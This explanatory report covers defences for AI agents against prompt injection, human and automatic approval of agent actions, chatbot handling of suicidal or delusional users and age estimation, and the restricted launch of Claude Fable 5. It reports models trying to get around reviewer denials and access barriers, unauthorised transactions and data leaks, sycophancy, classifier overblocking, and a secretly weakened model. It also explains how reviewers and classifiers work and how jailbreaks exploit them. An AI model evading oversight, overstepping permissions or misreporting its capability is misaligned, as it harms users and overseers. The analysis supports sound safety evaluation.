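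*Kairos* (2026) describes a system in which a fixed policy decides most actions and a model judges only the cases the policy can't settle. For example, an account number that appears only in an attacker's email fails the policy's check because it matches no trusted value. The system used 17.7% more tokens than an undefended agent in normal use and 33.6% more under attack, while CaMeL's overhead is about 180%.

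Argus works inside the operating system and blocks individual programs or network connections. The agent can then try another way to finish the task, and the task completion rate fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across four models. Attaching Argus took about 21 ms, once per session.

A defence that uses fewer tokens can still be slower. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), the defence Tool-Guard used less than half as many tokens as another defence, Progent, but took longer per task.

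Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote a program with branches for many possible situations, such as a pop-up covering the page. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add new actions, but a misleading screen could still make the agent take the wrong branch.

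### Permissions and human approval

Narrow permissions mean fewer decisions. If the pharmacy's agent can pay only known suppliers, up to $1,000 a day, the criminal's $5,000 transfer fails whatever the model outputs. But the manager has to update the supplier list when the pharmacy changes suppliers.

Attacks are also less likely to succeed when the user's request is precise. In *AutoDojo*, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7% of banking cases where the user left the action to the agent and 13.9% where the request was fully specified. "Pay the supplier $480" is therefore safer than "Do whatever this email asks", and takes the manager only a few extra seconds.

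For actions outside these limits, many products ask the user for approval. The best data come from coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most individual commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

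An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People seem to learn from repeated harmless prompts that the answer is always yes, and each interruption also gives them a reason to click quickly. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the pharmacy's manager would.

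Frequent permission prompts also lead people to turn the protection off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that allowed either any command or programs that can run almost anything.

Tracking where data came from can eliminate some unnecessary approval requests. Kolluri and colleagues ran AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals over the benchmark. When it asked only about actions that broke a data-origin policy, it needed 32.4 and completed just as many tasks.

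The team's own agent, Prudentia, plans around the policy and can also ask the user to approve a document instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten invoices, the manager could approve the email once instead of approving ten payments. With the o4-mini model, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, while FIDES, an earlier design, needed 36.8. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The manager would have to read the email carefully, because approving it would also make the agent trust any instructions hidden in it.

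Protection sometimes improves both security and answer quality. Kolluri and colleagues also tested agents on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, where attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. Prudentia blocked every attack without asking for approval. With every model, it also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, because the injected text could no longer distract it. However, the only legitimate tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, neither of which required the agent to act on what other people had written.

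### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a separate model that approves or denies actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer with two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no with a single token, and a slower check reasons about the actions the filter flags.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
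| Real actions beyond the user's request missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, if the manager wrote "sort out the supplier's account", a reviewer might treat this as consent to pay a disputed bill.

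The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the emails or web pages the agent has read, so an attacker's text can't influence it directly. But it also can't determine whether an account number came from a genuine invoice, which CaMeL's labels are meant to track.

In the experiment with the paid testers, the automatic reviewer blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers caught only six of those 116, so adding their review would have raised the total caught to 89.6%. A careful expert would probably do better, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

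OpenAI combines a reviewer with a sandbox, a restricted environment in which its coding agent, Codex, can work without asking for approval. The sandbox limits where the agent can write files and whether it can use the network, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on the company's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, whereas with manual approval it would have stopped 720 times.

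The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. This suggests few false alarms, but users approve almost everything, so their decisions are a poor standard of correctness. In tests with simulated dangers, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's request. It also caught 99.3% of injection attacks that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data, but only 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the additional misses were not serious.

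Both companies' systems give the agent a reason with each denial, so after a false alarm the agent usually has to try again rather than abandon the whole task. Anthropic's system escalates to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's stops after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

The developers say much less about delay. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says only that the reviewer "may have a small impact" on tokens, cost and waiting time. Most of the saving comes from skipping checks on low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them within a project, which can let harm through. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios, partly because many were file edits that the reviewer never saw. The test used deliberately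 difficult scenarios, so that rate doesn't apply to ordinary work.

In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its latest Claude models with the automatic reviewer, and an average of 0.09% succeeded without it. The Claude models evidently provided most of the protection. OpenAI's reviewer made a much bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, cutting the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The testers developed the attacks against an older Claude model and left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools.

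A reviewer is less useful if the agent tries to get around its decisions. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so after a denial in 5% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra looked for a way around other barriers, such as "access denied" messages, in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

OpenAI also tested in simulated workplaces whether the models would make unauthorised transactions or leak data. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, but each had a safe solution. By default, the agents users get have a confirmation policy, which is their instructions on when to stop and ask for approval.

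| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks, without the policy | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks, with the policy | 8.8% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented most of Sol's unauthorised transactions but made less difference to Astra, which made fewer to begin with. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks. The rates should be lower in ordinary use, because OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes. Even so, a model that follows written instructions about payments most of the time is less reliable than a payment tool that blocks payments above a limit. The pharmacy could use both the policy and the limit, and have the manager review only payments to new accounts.

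## Measurements of sensitive conversations in consumer chatbots

Most people who tell a chatbot that they want to die aren't trying to break its rules, so the number of attacks it blocks doesn't measure how well it responds to them. The same is true of people with delusions, people with questions about their medicines, and children. The company has to notice these users among hundreds of millions of others and make sure the chatbot answers them well.

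### Why the costs differ from weapons misuse

A chatbot's refusal may hurt someone in distress, whereas few people come to harm when it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that if a chatbot withdraws when someone reveals suicidal thoughts, that person may feel dismissed or abandoned, or be discouraged from seeking further help.

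The threshold formula therefore needs another term. Let R be the harm that a refusal does to someone who really is at risk. Refusing is better than answering when

p > B / (B + H − R).

If H is 100 and B is 1, the threshold rises from about 1% when R is 0 to about 9% when R is 90. If R equals H, refusing is never better. Safe-completion training aims for replies that keep R small by offering support and leaving out the lethal details.

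Warning signs can also build up over many messages, and a check that reads one message at a time will miss the connection between them. For example, a question about how many packets of tablets a shop will sell at once is ordinary on its own, but it is a warning sign if the user wrote an hour earlier that he saw no reason to go on.

A slower answer may be acceptable if it is better. Paid participants in the earlier delay experiment were no less satisfied after waiting 9 or 20 seconds, though someone in crisis might react differently. A company can also show a helpline number without waiting for the answer. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and displays a banner with local helplines. A false alarm shows someone a number they don't need, so the classifier's threshold can be low.

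Medical questions involve a similar trade-off, because refusing to answer can leave a patient taking the wrong dose. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes a test of 5,000 realistic health conversations, built with 262 physicians. Each conversation has its own marking scheme, written by a physician. OpenAI found that models wrote better responses to the test examples than experts did. This is good evidence about written advice, but the outcome for a customer asking about antibiotics also depends on whether she mentions all her medicines.

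### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each area, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to the warning signs and to good and bad responses, and outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then estimated how much traffic showed these signs and how often ChatGPT's responses fell short of the guides.

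| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Fall in poor answers, real traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in poor answers, graded by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |
| Good answers in automated tests, before and after | 77% → 91% | 27% → 92% | 50% → 97% |

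The clinicians compared an updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, but the baseline for the traffic and automated figures is the GPT-5 of August 2025. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer calculated from this that about 1.2 million people a week had conversations that indicated suicidal plans or intent, and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share of users who indicate suicidal plans or intent has stayed the same, they now number about 1.5 million. Spending five minutes each week reviewing each person's conversations would take more than 3,000 full-time staff.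 Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the team doing such work is tiny and can't keep up.

Shares this small are hard to measure. At OpenAI's estimated rate, 500 of every million messages would show signs of suicidal thoughts. A detector that caught all 500 but also flagged 0.1% of the harmless messages would add about 1,000 false alarms and triple the count. For psychosis or mania, the same detector would inflate the count elevenfold. OpenAI says it must tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially. The post doesn't give error rates for OpenAI's own detector.

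The reductions are also hard to interpret without the starting rates. A fall in poor answers from 20% to 7% is a 65% reduction, and so is a fall from 2% to 0.7%. If each of 1.2 million people received one relevant answer a week, a 7% rate would leave 84,000 people with a poor answer, and a 0.7% rate would leave 8,400. The automated tests can't be used to tell which rate is closer to that in real conversations, because OpenAI deliberately filled them with difficult cases.

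Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 responses and agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of them. If each expert considered half of the responses poor, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Since experts disagree on about a quarter of the responses, a score of 97% on an automated test mainly measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's guide.

### Long conversations and later figures

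OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 models remained more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. Short tests can be misleading. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that involved clear risk, and Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. In conversations of several messages, the scores were 56% and 86%, a difference that the single-message test mostly missed. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, so its better scores came with very little over-refusal.

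Anthropic also asked its models to continue real conversations that had already gone wrong with older versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of the conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, up from 36% for Opus 4.1. A similar test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which can reinforce delusions. Opus 4.5 recovered in 10% of these conversations, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, sometimes more than users liked, and attributes the difference to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

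Danger can also emerge over separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI also did not publish the starting rates for these tests.

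The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contain mistakes. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious with someone who was never at risk. In ordinary conversations, testers had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries, so the summaries seem to do little harm to answer quality. However, the company has to store notes about highly sensitive conversations.

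### Routing to slower models

*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5 Thinking. The switch would happen when the system detected a sign of acute distress, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI said it would use reasoning models because they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

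This is a cascade whose second stage answers the user instead of deciding whether to block. The user gets a slower and probably more careful answer, whereas fallback in weapons-related cases sends a request to a weaker model. Switching models also needs little extra computing. If a reasoning answer takes ten times as much computing as an ordinary one, switching 0.15% of messages, three times the share OpenAI estimated to show suicidal signs, would raise total computing by about 1.4%.

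But false alarms still have drawbacks. People who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that its replies had changed, and many objected to being switched without notice. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switched models one message at a time and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This did not fully answer the objection, since people who don't suspect a switch have no reason to ask. Neither the announcement nor the reply gave the share of messages switched or the share switched by mistake, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the router mostly caught people in distress or people who were just writing about their feelings.

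A notice could have met the objection with almost no added delay, though a badly worded one might make a distressed person feel judged. OpenAI has since improved its default models, and there is less reason to switch models if the default one handles distress well. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the first such update to 3 October 2025, days after the complaints. GPT-4o is also no longer available in the ChatGPT app. OpenAI's May 2026 account of its safeguards covers better training and safety summaries but doesn't mention routing.

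### Estimating a user's age

Deciding which users are children is another classification problem, and both kinds of error do harm. The system may withhold protection from a child it treats as an adult, or functions from an adult it treats as a child.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the start of age estimation in January 2026. The system uses signals such as general conversation topics, time of day and account age. Since August, it has placed suspected minors in ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes stronger protections, study tools and parental controls. Parents who link their accounts can get alerts in some high-risk situations.

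Adults whom ChatGPT mistakenly treats as minors lose access to romantic, sexual and violent roleplay, some graphic content and certain features. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, they can appeal by giving a live selfie or government ID to another company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI called the possible need for ID a "privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one.

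When OpenAI first described its age-detection plan, it said it would treat users as under 18 if it wasn't confident of their age. Even so, the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Keegan in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. That figure predates ChatGPT for Teens. There is no comparable rate for adults classified as minors, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who objected to proving their age.

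Suppose that 50,000 of a million accounts registered to adults belong to minors. With a 12% miss rate, the system would move 44,000 of them to teen mode and leave 6,000 unprotected. If it also wrongly moved 3% of the adults, that would add 28,500 accounts, or 39% of all those moved. These adults would notice and could appeal, but the 6,000 minors would be harder to find because few teenagers would report that their accounts had too few restrictions.

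Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over instead of offering a separate teen product. Its classifiers flag users who say they are younger, and the company disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. An adult who is wrongly flagged could lose the whole account, so confirming age first matters more than it would if a flag only changed the account's settings.

### Independent tests of crisis answers

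Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an external test of chatbot models in August 2026. In the test, 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from about eight developers. Automated judges graded 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

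Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This supports the companies' claims of improvement. However, Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, so they may have behaved differently in the consumer apps.

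The remaining failures often began with a practical task. Some models helped with fiction about suicide when details suggested that it was about the user, and a few helped with farewell notes. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios. Safe-completion training rewards the helpfulness that leads to these failures. A model that refused all requests for fiction about suicide would avoid the failures involving fiction, but it would over-refuse by also turning away novelists.

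Transluce also found that, apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the developer interface, so most of the protection came from the models.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported much less favourable results for teen mode. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts in total, using the same set before and after the August 2026 launch. ChatGPT continued to refuse explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, it failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the institute considered warranted, and it fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of five severe harms.

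Parents received no alerts when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Waiting for a pattern may reduce false alarms, which could needlessly expose a teenager's private thoughts to a parent, but it does not help a teenager who opens an account during a crisis.

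The institute also registered test accounts as adults and told ChatGPT that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but over many days the accounts never moved to teen mode. The test shows that the system can fail to act on a very strong signal of age. It doesn't give an error rate for real teenagers, because the test accounts may have lacked the habits that the estimator uses to identify them.

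The two studies are compatible, since Transluce found that models had mostly stopped doing harmful things in obvious crises, while the institute found that ChatGPT often left out something helpful. Common Sense Media (2025), the institute's parent organisation, had earlier found the same weakness in several chatbots, which handled explicit mentions of suicide better than scattered warning signs. Neither tester is entirely separate from the industry. Transluce received data and special access from developers, and the institute gets some funding from companies whose products it may test, though it says it has full editorial control.

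### The lawsuits and the limits of company data

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted. It also claims that tens of thousands of Florida users are under 13. Apart from OpenAI's public statements, the state makes its allegations "upon information and belief", meaning it thinks they are true but has not yet proved them.

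Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that its protections for young people lead the industry. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all of the incidents may predate ChatGPT for Teens, though the states doubt that the current version is any safer.

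These complaints can't show how often ChatGPT fails, because lawyers look for the worst cases and a consumer protection claim depends largely on whether the company misled people about the risks. A company's average can't disprove a particular case either, since a model that answers 99.9% of suicidal users well could still contribute to a death.

OpenAI's traffic data can show whether answers that break its own guide are becoming rarer, provided the guide and the detector stay the same. OpenAI also has far more real conversations than any outside tester. But it uses the same guide to train its models and to measure them, so a model's results can improve because it has learned to follow the guide, even where the guide is wrong. The results also leave out conversations that the detector misses. If the detector misses people who hint at suicide, the measured failure rate could fall while ChatGPT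 continued to fail them.

Traffic data also doesn't cover what happens after a conversation. Anthropic found that people's messages typically became more positive during conversations about personal problems, but researchers can't tell from this whether those people slept better, called a friend or harmed themselves the next day. To find out, they would have to follow people who agreed to take part. Outsiders can more easily check the definitions. Transluce has released its transcripts, simulated users and grading rules, so a clinician who disagrees with a rule can change it and grade the same conversations again.

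## The release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that it knew would flag many harmless requests. It had offered an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. It had judged that model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release generally. Fable 5 was its first attempt to offer that level of ability to everyone. Anthropic accepted worse answers on some subjects in return for stronger security and an earlier release. It reversed one of its decisions within two days and retrained its classifiers in June and again in August.

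### The launch

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which did not have the cybersecurity safeguards. The public version, Fable 5, had classifiers to flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which is the use of a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the app displayed a notice. Anthropic reported from early data that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback.

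That average covers every subject, but in biology fallback was almost certain because Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models gives one reason for its concern. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an LLM expert, used the model to plan defences against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists did better than all three teams with specialists. Six teams are too few for a precise estimate, but a model that makes up for missing expertise could also help someone trying to build a weapon.

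A classifier can't easily tell whether a biology request is meant for making medicine or for poisoning someone. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request to do similar work could come from a drug company or from someone who wants to make a poison.

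The classifiers also flagged harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, though Fable answered it normally soon afterwards. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a downgrade for a question about how cancer misinformation spreads online. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports that even a greeting was blocked.

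Fallback made many of these mistakes minor, because Opus 4.8 can explain what protein is. Fallback can therefore justify a lower threshold for flagging requests than refusal can. Developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were less protected from these mistakes. By default, the API refused a flagged request and gave a reason, and developers had to set up any fallback themselves.

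### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for deliberate overblocking. The company sets the classifier to flag even requests that are probably harmless, so only those that look very clearly safe get through. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

A wide margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose an attacker can lower a request's score by 0.2 by disguising it. With a threshold of 0.7, the attacker can get an answer to a request that would normally score 0.89. With a threshold of 0.4, the disguise works only for requests that would normally score below 0.6, and most of those may be harmless.

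Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by breaking into it, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other public models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
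| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, studying how malware works | Allow, and treat any block as a likely false positive |

The distinction between flaws that other models can and can't find follows the principle that a missed harm should count only to the extent that blocking would have prevented it. The boundary should therefore move as other public models improve.

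The launch safeguards resisted the attacks that Anthropic and its partners tried. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. One partner tried harmful single-message requests with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

Anthropic argues that the wide margin let it release the model sooner. Waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Programmers, lawyers and analysts would have gone without the new model during that time, and biologists would have gained nothing, since they could use Opus 4.8 either way. This is a good argument for a temporary margin, but it weakens the longer the margin lasts, because biologists fall further behind everyone else.

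TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* reported the day after launch that security specialists were complaining too. Matt Suiche, who works at a security startup, said that Fable treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work, "and you get downgraded" (quoted by AIChief). Anthropic itself classes secure coding as benign, so these blocks were errors by its own standard. They could also harm security, because developers who find that the word "secure" gets them a weaker model may leave it out of their requests. Suiche thought the filter worked largely by keywords. Anthropic describes its classifiers as AI systems, but a classifier with a wide enough margin can behave much like a keyword filter. Suiche still called the strictness understandable at such an early stage.

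### The hidden limit on AI research

The fiercest criticism concerned a paragraph on page 13 of the 319-page system card. Anthropic did not want to help other companies develop powerful models without adequate safeguards, so it made Fable 5 less effective at helping with frontier LLM development, such as building the infrastructure that trains large models. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the original text, which stated that these limits would "not be visible to the user".

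Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. A longer quotation in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the blog thezvi, lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal numbers as it runs (steering vectors), and training a small set of extra parameters. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

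Anthropic justified secrecy by arguing that an invisible safeguard can be narrower. If a safeguard is visible, an attacker can reword a request until the notice stops appearing and know that the rewording has worked. The company therefore needs a wide margin, which catches more harmless requests. With an invisible safeguard, the attacker gets a plausible answer every time and must test its quality to find out whether the rewording worked, so the company can set the boundary closer to the requests it wants to stop. Anthropic said this had allowed it to ship quickly "with very few false positives", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

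A false positive does more damage when the user isn't told about it. A researcher who sees a notice can reword the request or use another model, but one who unknowingly gets weaker code may build on it, publish a benchmark result that understates the model's ability, or waste days looking for a mistake elsewhere. Users also can't report errors they can't see, so Anthropic would have lost a useful way to find and fix them.

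The damage to trust extended well beyond 0.03% of traffic, because anyone who got a disappointing answer could now suspect that Anthropic had weakened it. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was increasing an imbalance of power because it would use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same.

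Late on 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible and send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", and a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The change addressed the secrecy but not Howard's objection, since other developers still could not get Fable 5's full help. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

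Anthropic was right to reverse the decision. Secrecy gives everyone a reason to doubt the answers they get, and that harm outweighs the benefit of a narrower boundary, which spares a small number of people a visible downgrade.

### The 0.05% figure

Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, which relays a Fast Company article, puts the share of queries that fall back at about 0.05% and attributes the figure to Anthropic. This matches neither figure Anthropic published at launch, which were under 5% of sessions for visible fallbacks and about 0.03% of traffic for the hidden limit.

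The 5% and 0.05% figures could both be correct, because one is a share of sessions and the other a share of queries. If nearly 5% of sessions had one fallback each, the average session would need about 100 queries for both figures to hold. That seems far too many for ordinary chat, though an agent can make that many requests during a long task. The 0.05% figure may instead refer only to the limit on AI development, since the same article relays Anthropic's argument about visible and hidden safeguards, which concerned that limit.

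The figure is also not directly comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate of Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because that system covered a much narrower range of subjects. None of these numbers is a false positive rate, because they all include requests that the classifiers flagged correctly.

### What fallback did to benchmark scores

Outside testers had to decide how to score questions that Fable 5 itself did not answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, compares their choices. The testing company Vals AI published one set of scores in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused and another in which every refusal counted as a failure.

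| Test | With fallback to Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (a range of professional tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

The difference on GPQA Diamond was 37.6 percentage points. It includes only the refused questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that share of the test, and about 40% if Opus 4.8 was right about 93% of the time. On the Vals Index, where few tasks concern science or security, the difference was only 0.22 points.

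The lower score applies to developers who send science questions through the API without setting up fallback. People who used the apps got close to the higher score, which placed Fable 5 second on that test. Fallback can't have lowered their score on GPQA Diamond by more than 6.8 points, since the maximum is 100%. The loss could be larger on tasks where Opus 4.8 is further from a perfect score.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, is harder. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself. When its safeguards diverted some or all of a task to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, and the overall rate was 22.0%. If d is the share of tasks diverted, then

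22.8 × (1 − d) + 17.6 × d = 22.0,

d = (22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) ≈ 15%.

Because the published rates are rounded, the safeguards could have diverted anywhere from about 13% to 17% of the tasks. The article also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which is outside that range. If the safeguards had diverted 35%, the overall pass rate would have been 21.0%. The testers may have counted refusals differently from diversions.

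The 5.2-point difference between the two pass rates doesn't measure the quality lost through fallback, because the classifiers flagged mainly science tasks, which may be harder or easier than the rest for any model. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the whole test when it worked alone, slightly less than the 17.6% pass rate on diverted tasks. The diverted tasks may have been a little easier than average, or the work Fable 5 did before the switch may have helped.

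To measure the loss from fallback directly, a tester would have to run the diverted tasks on Mythos 5, which does not have the classifiers and which Anthropic had not released to the public. Fallback reduced the overall score by 0.8 points if Fable 5 would have passed 22.8% of the diverted tasks, and by 1.9 points if it would have passed 30%.

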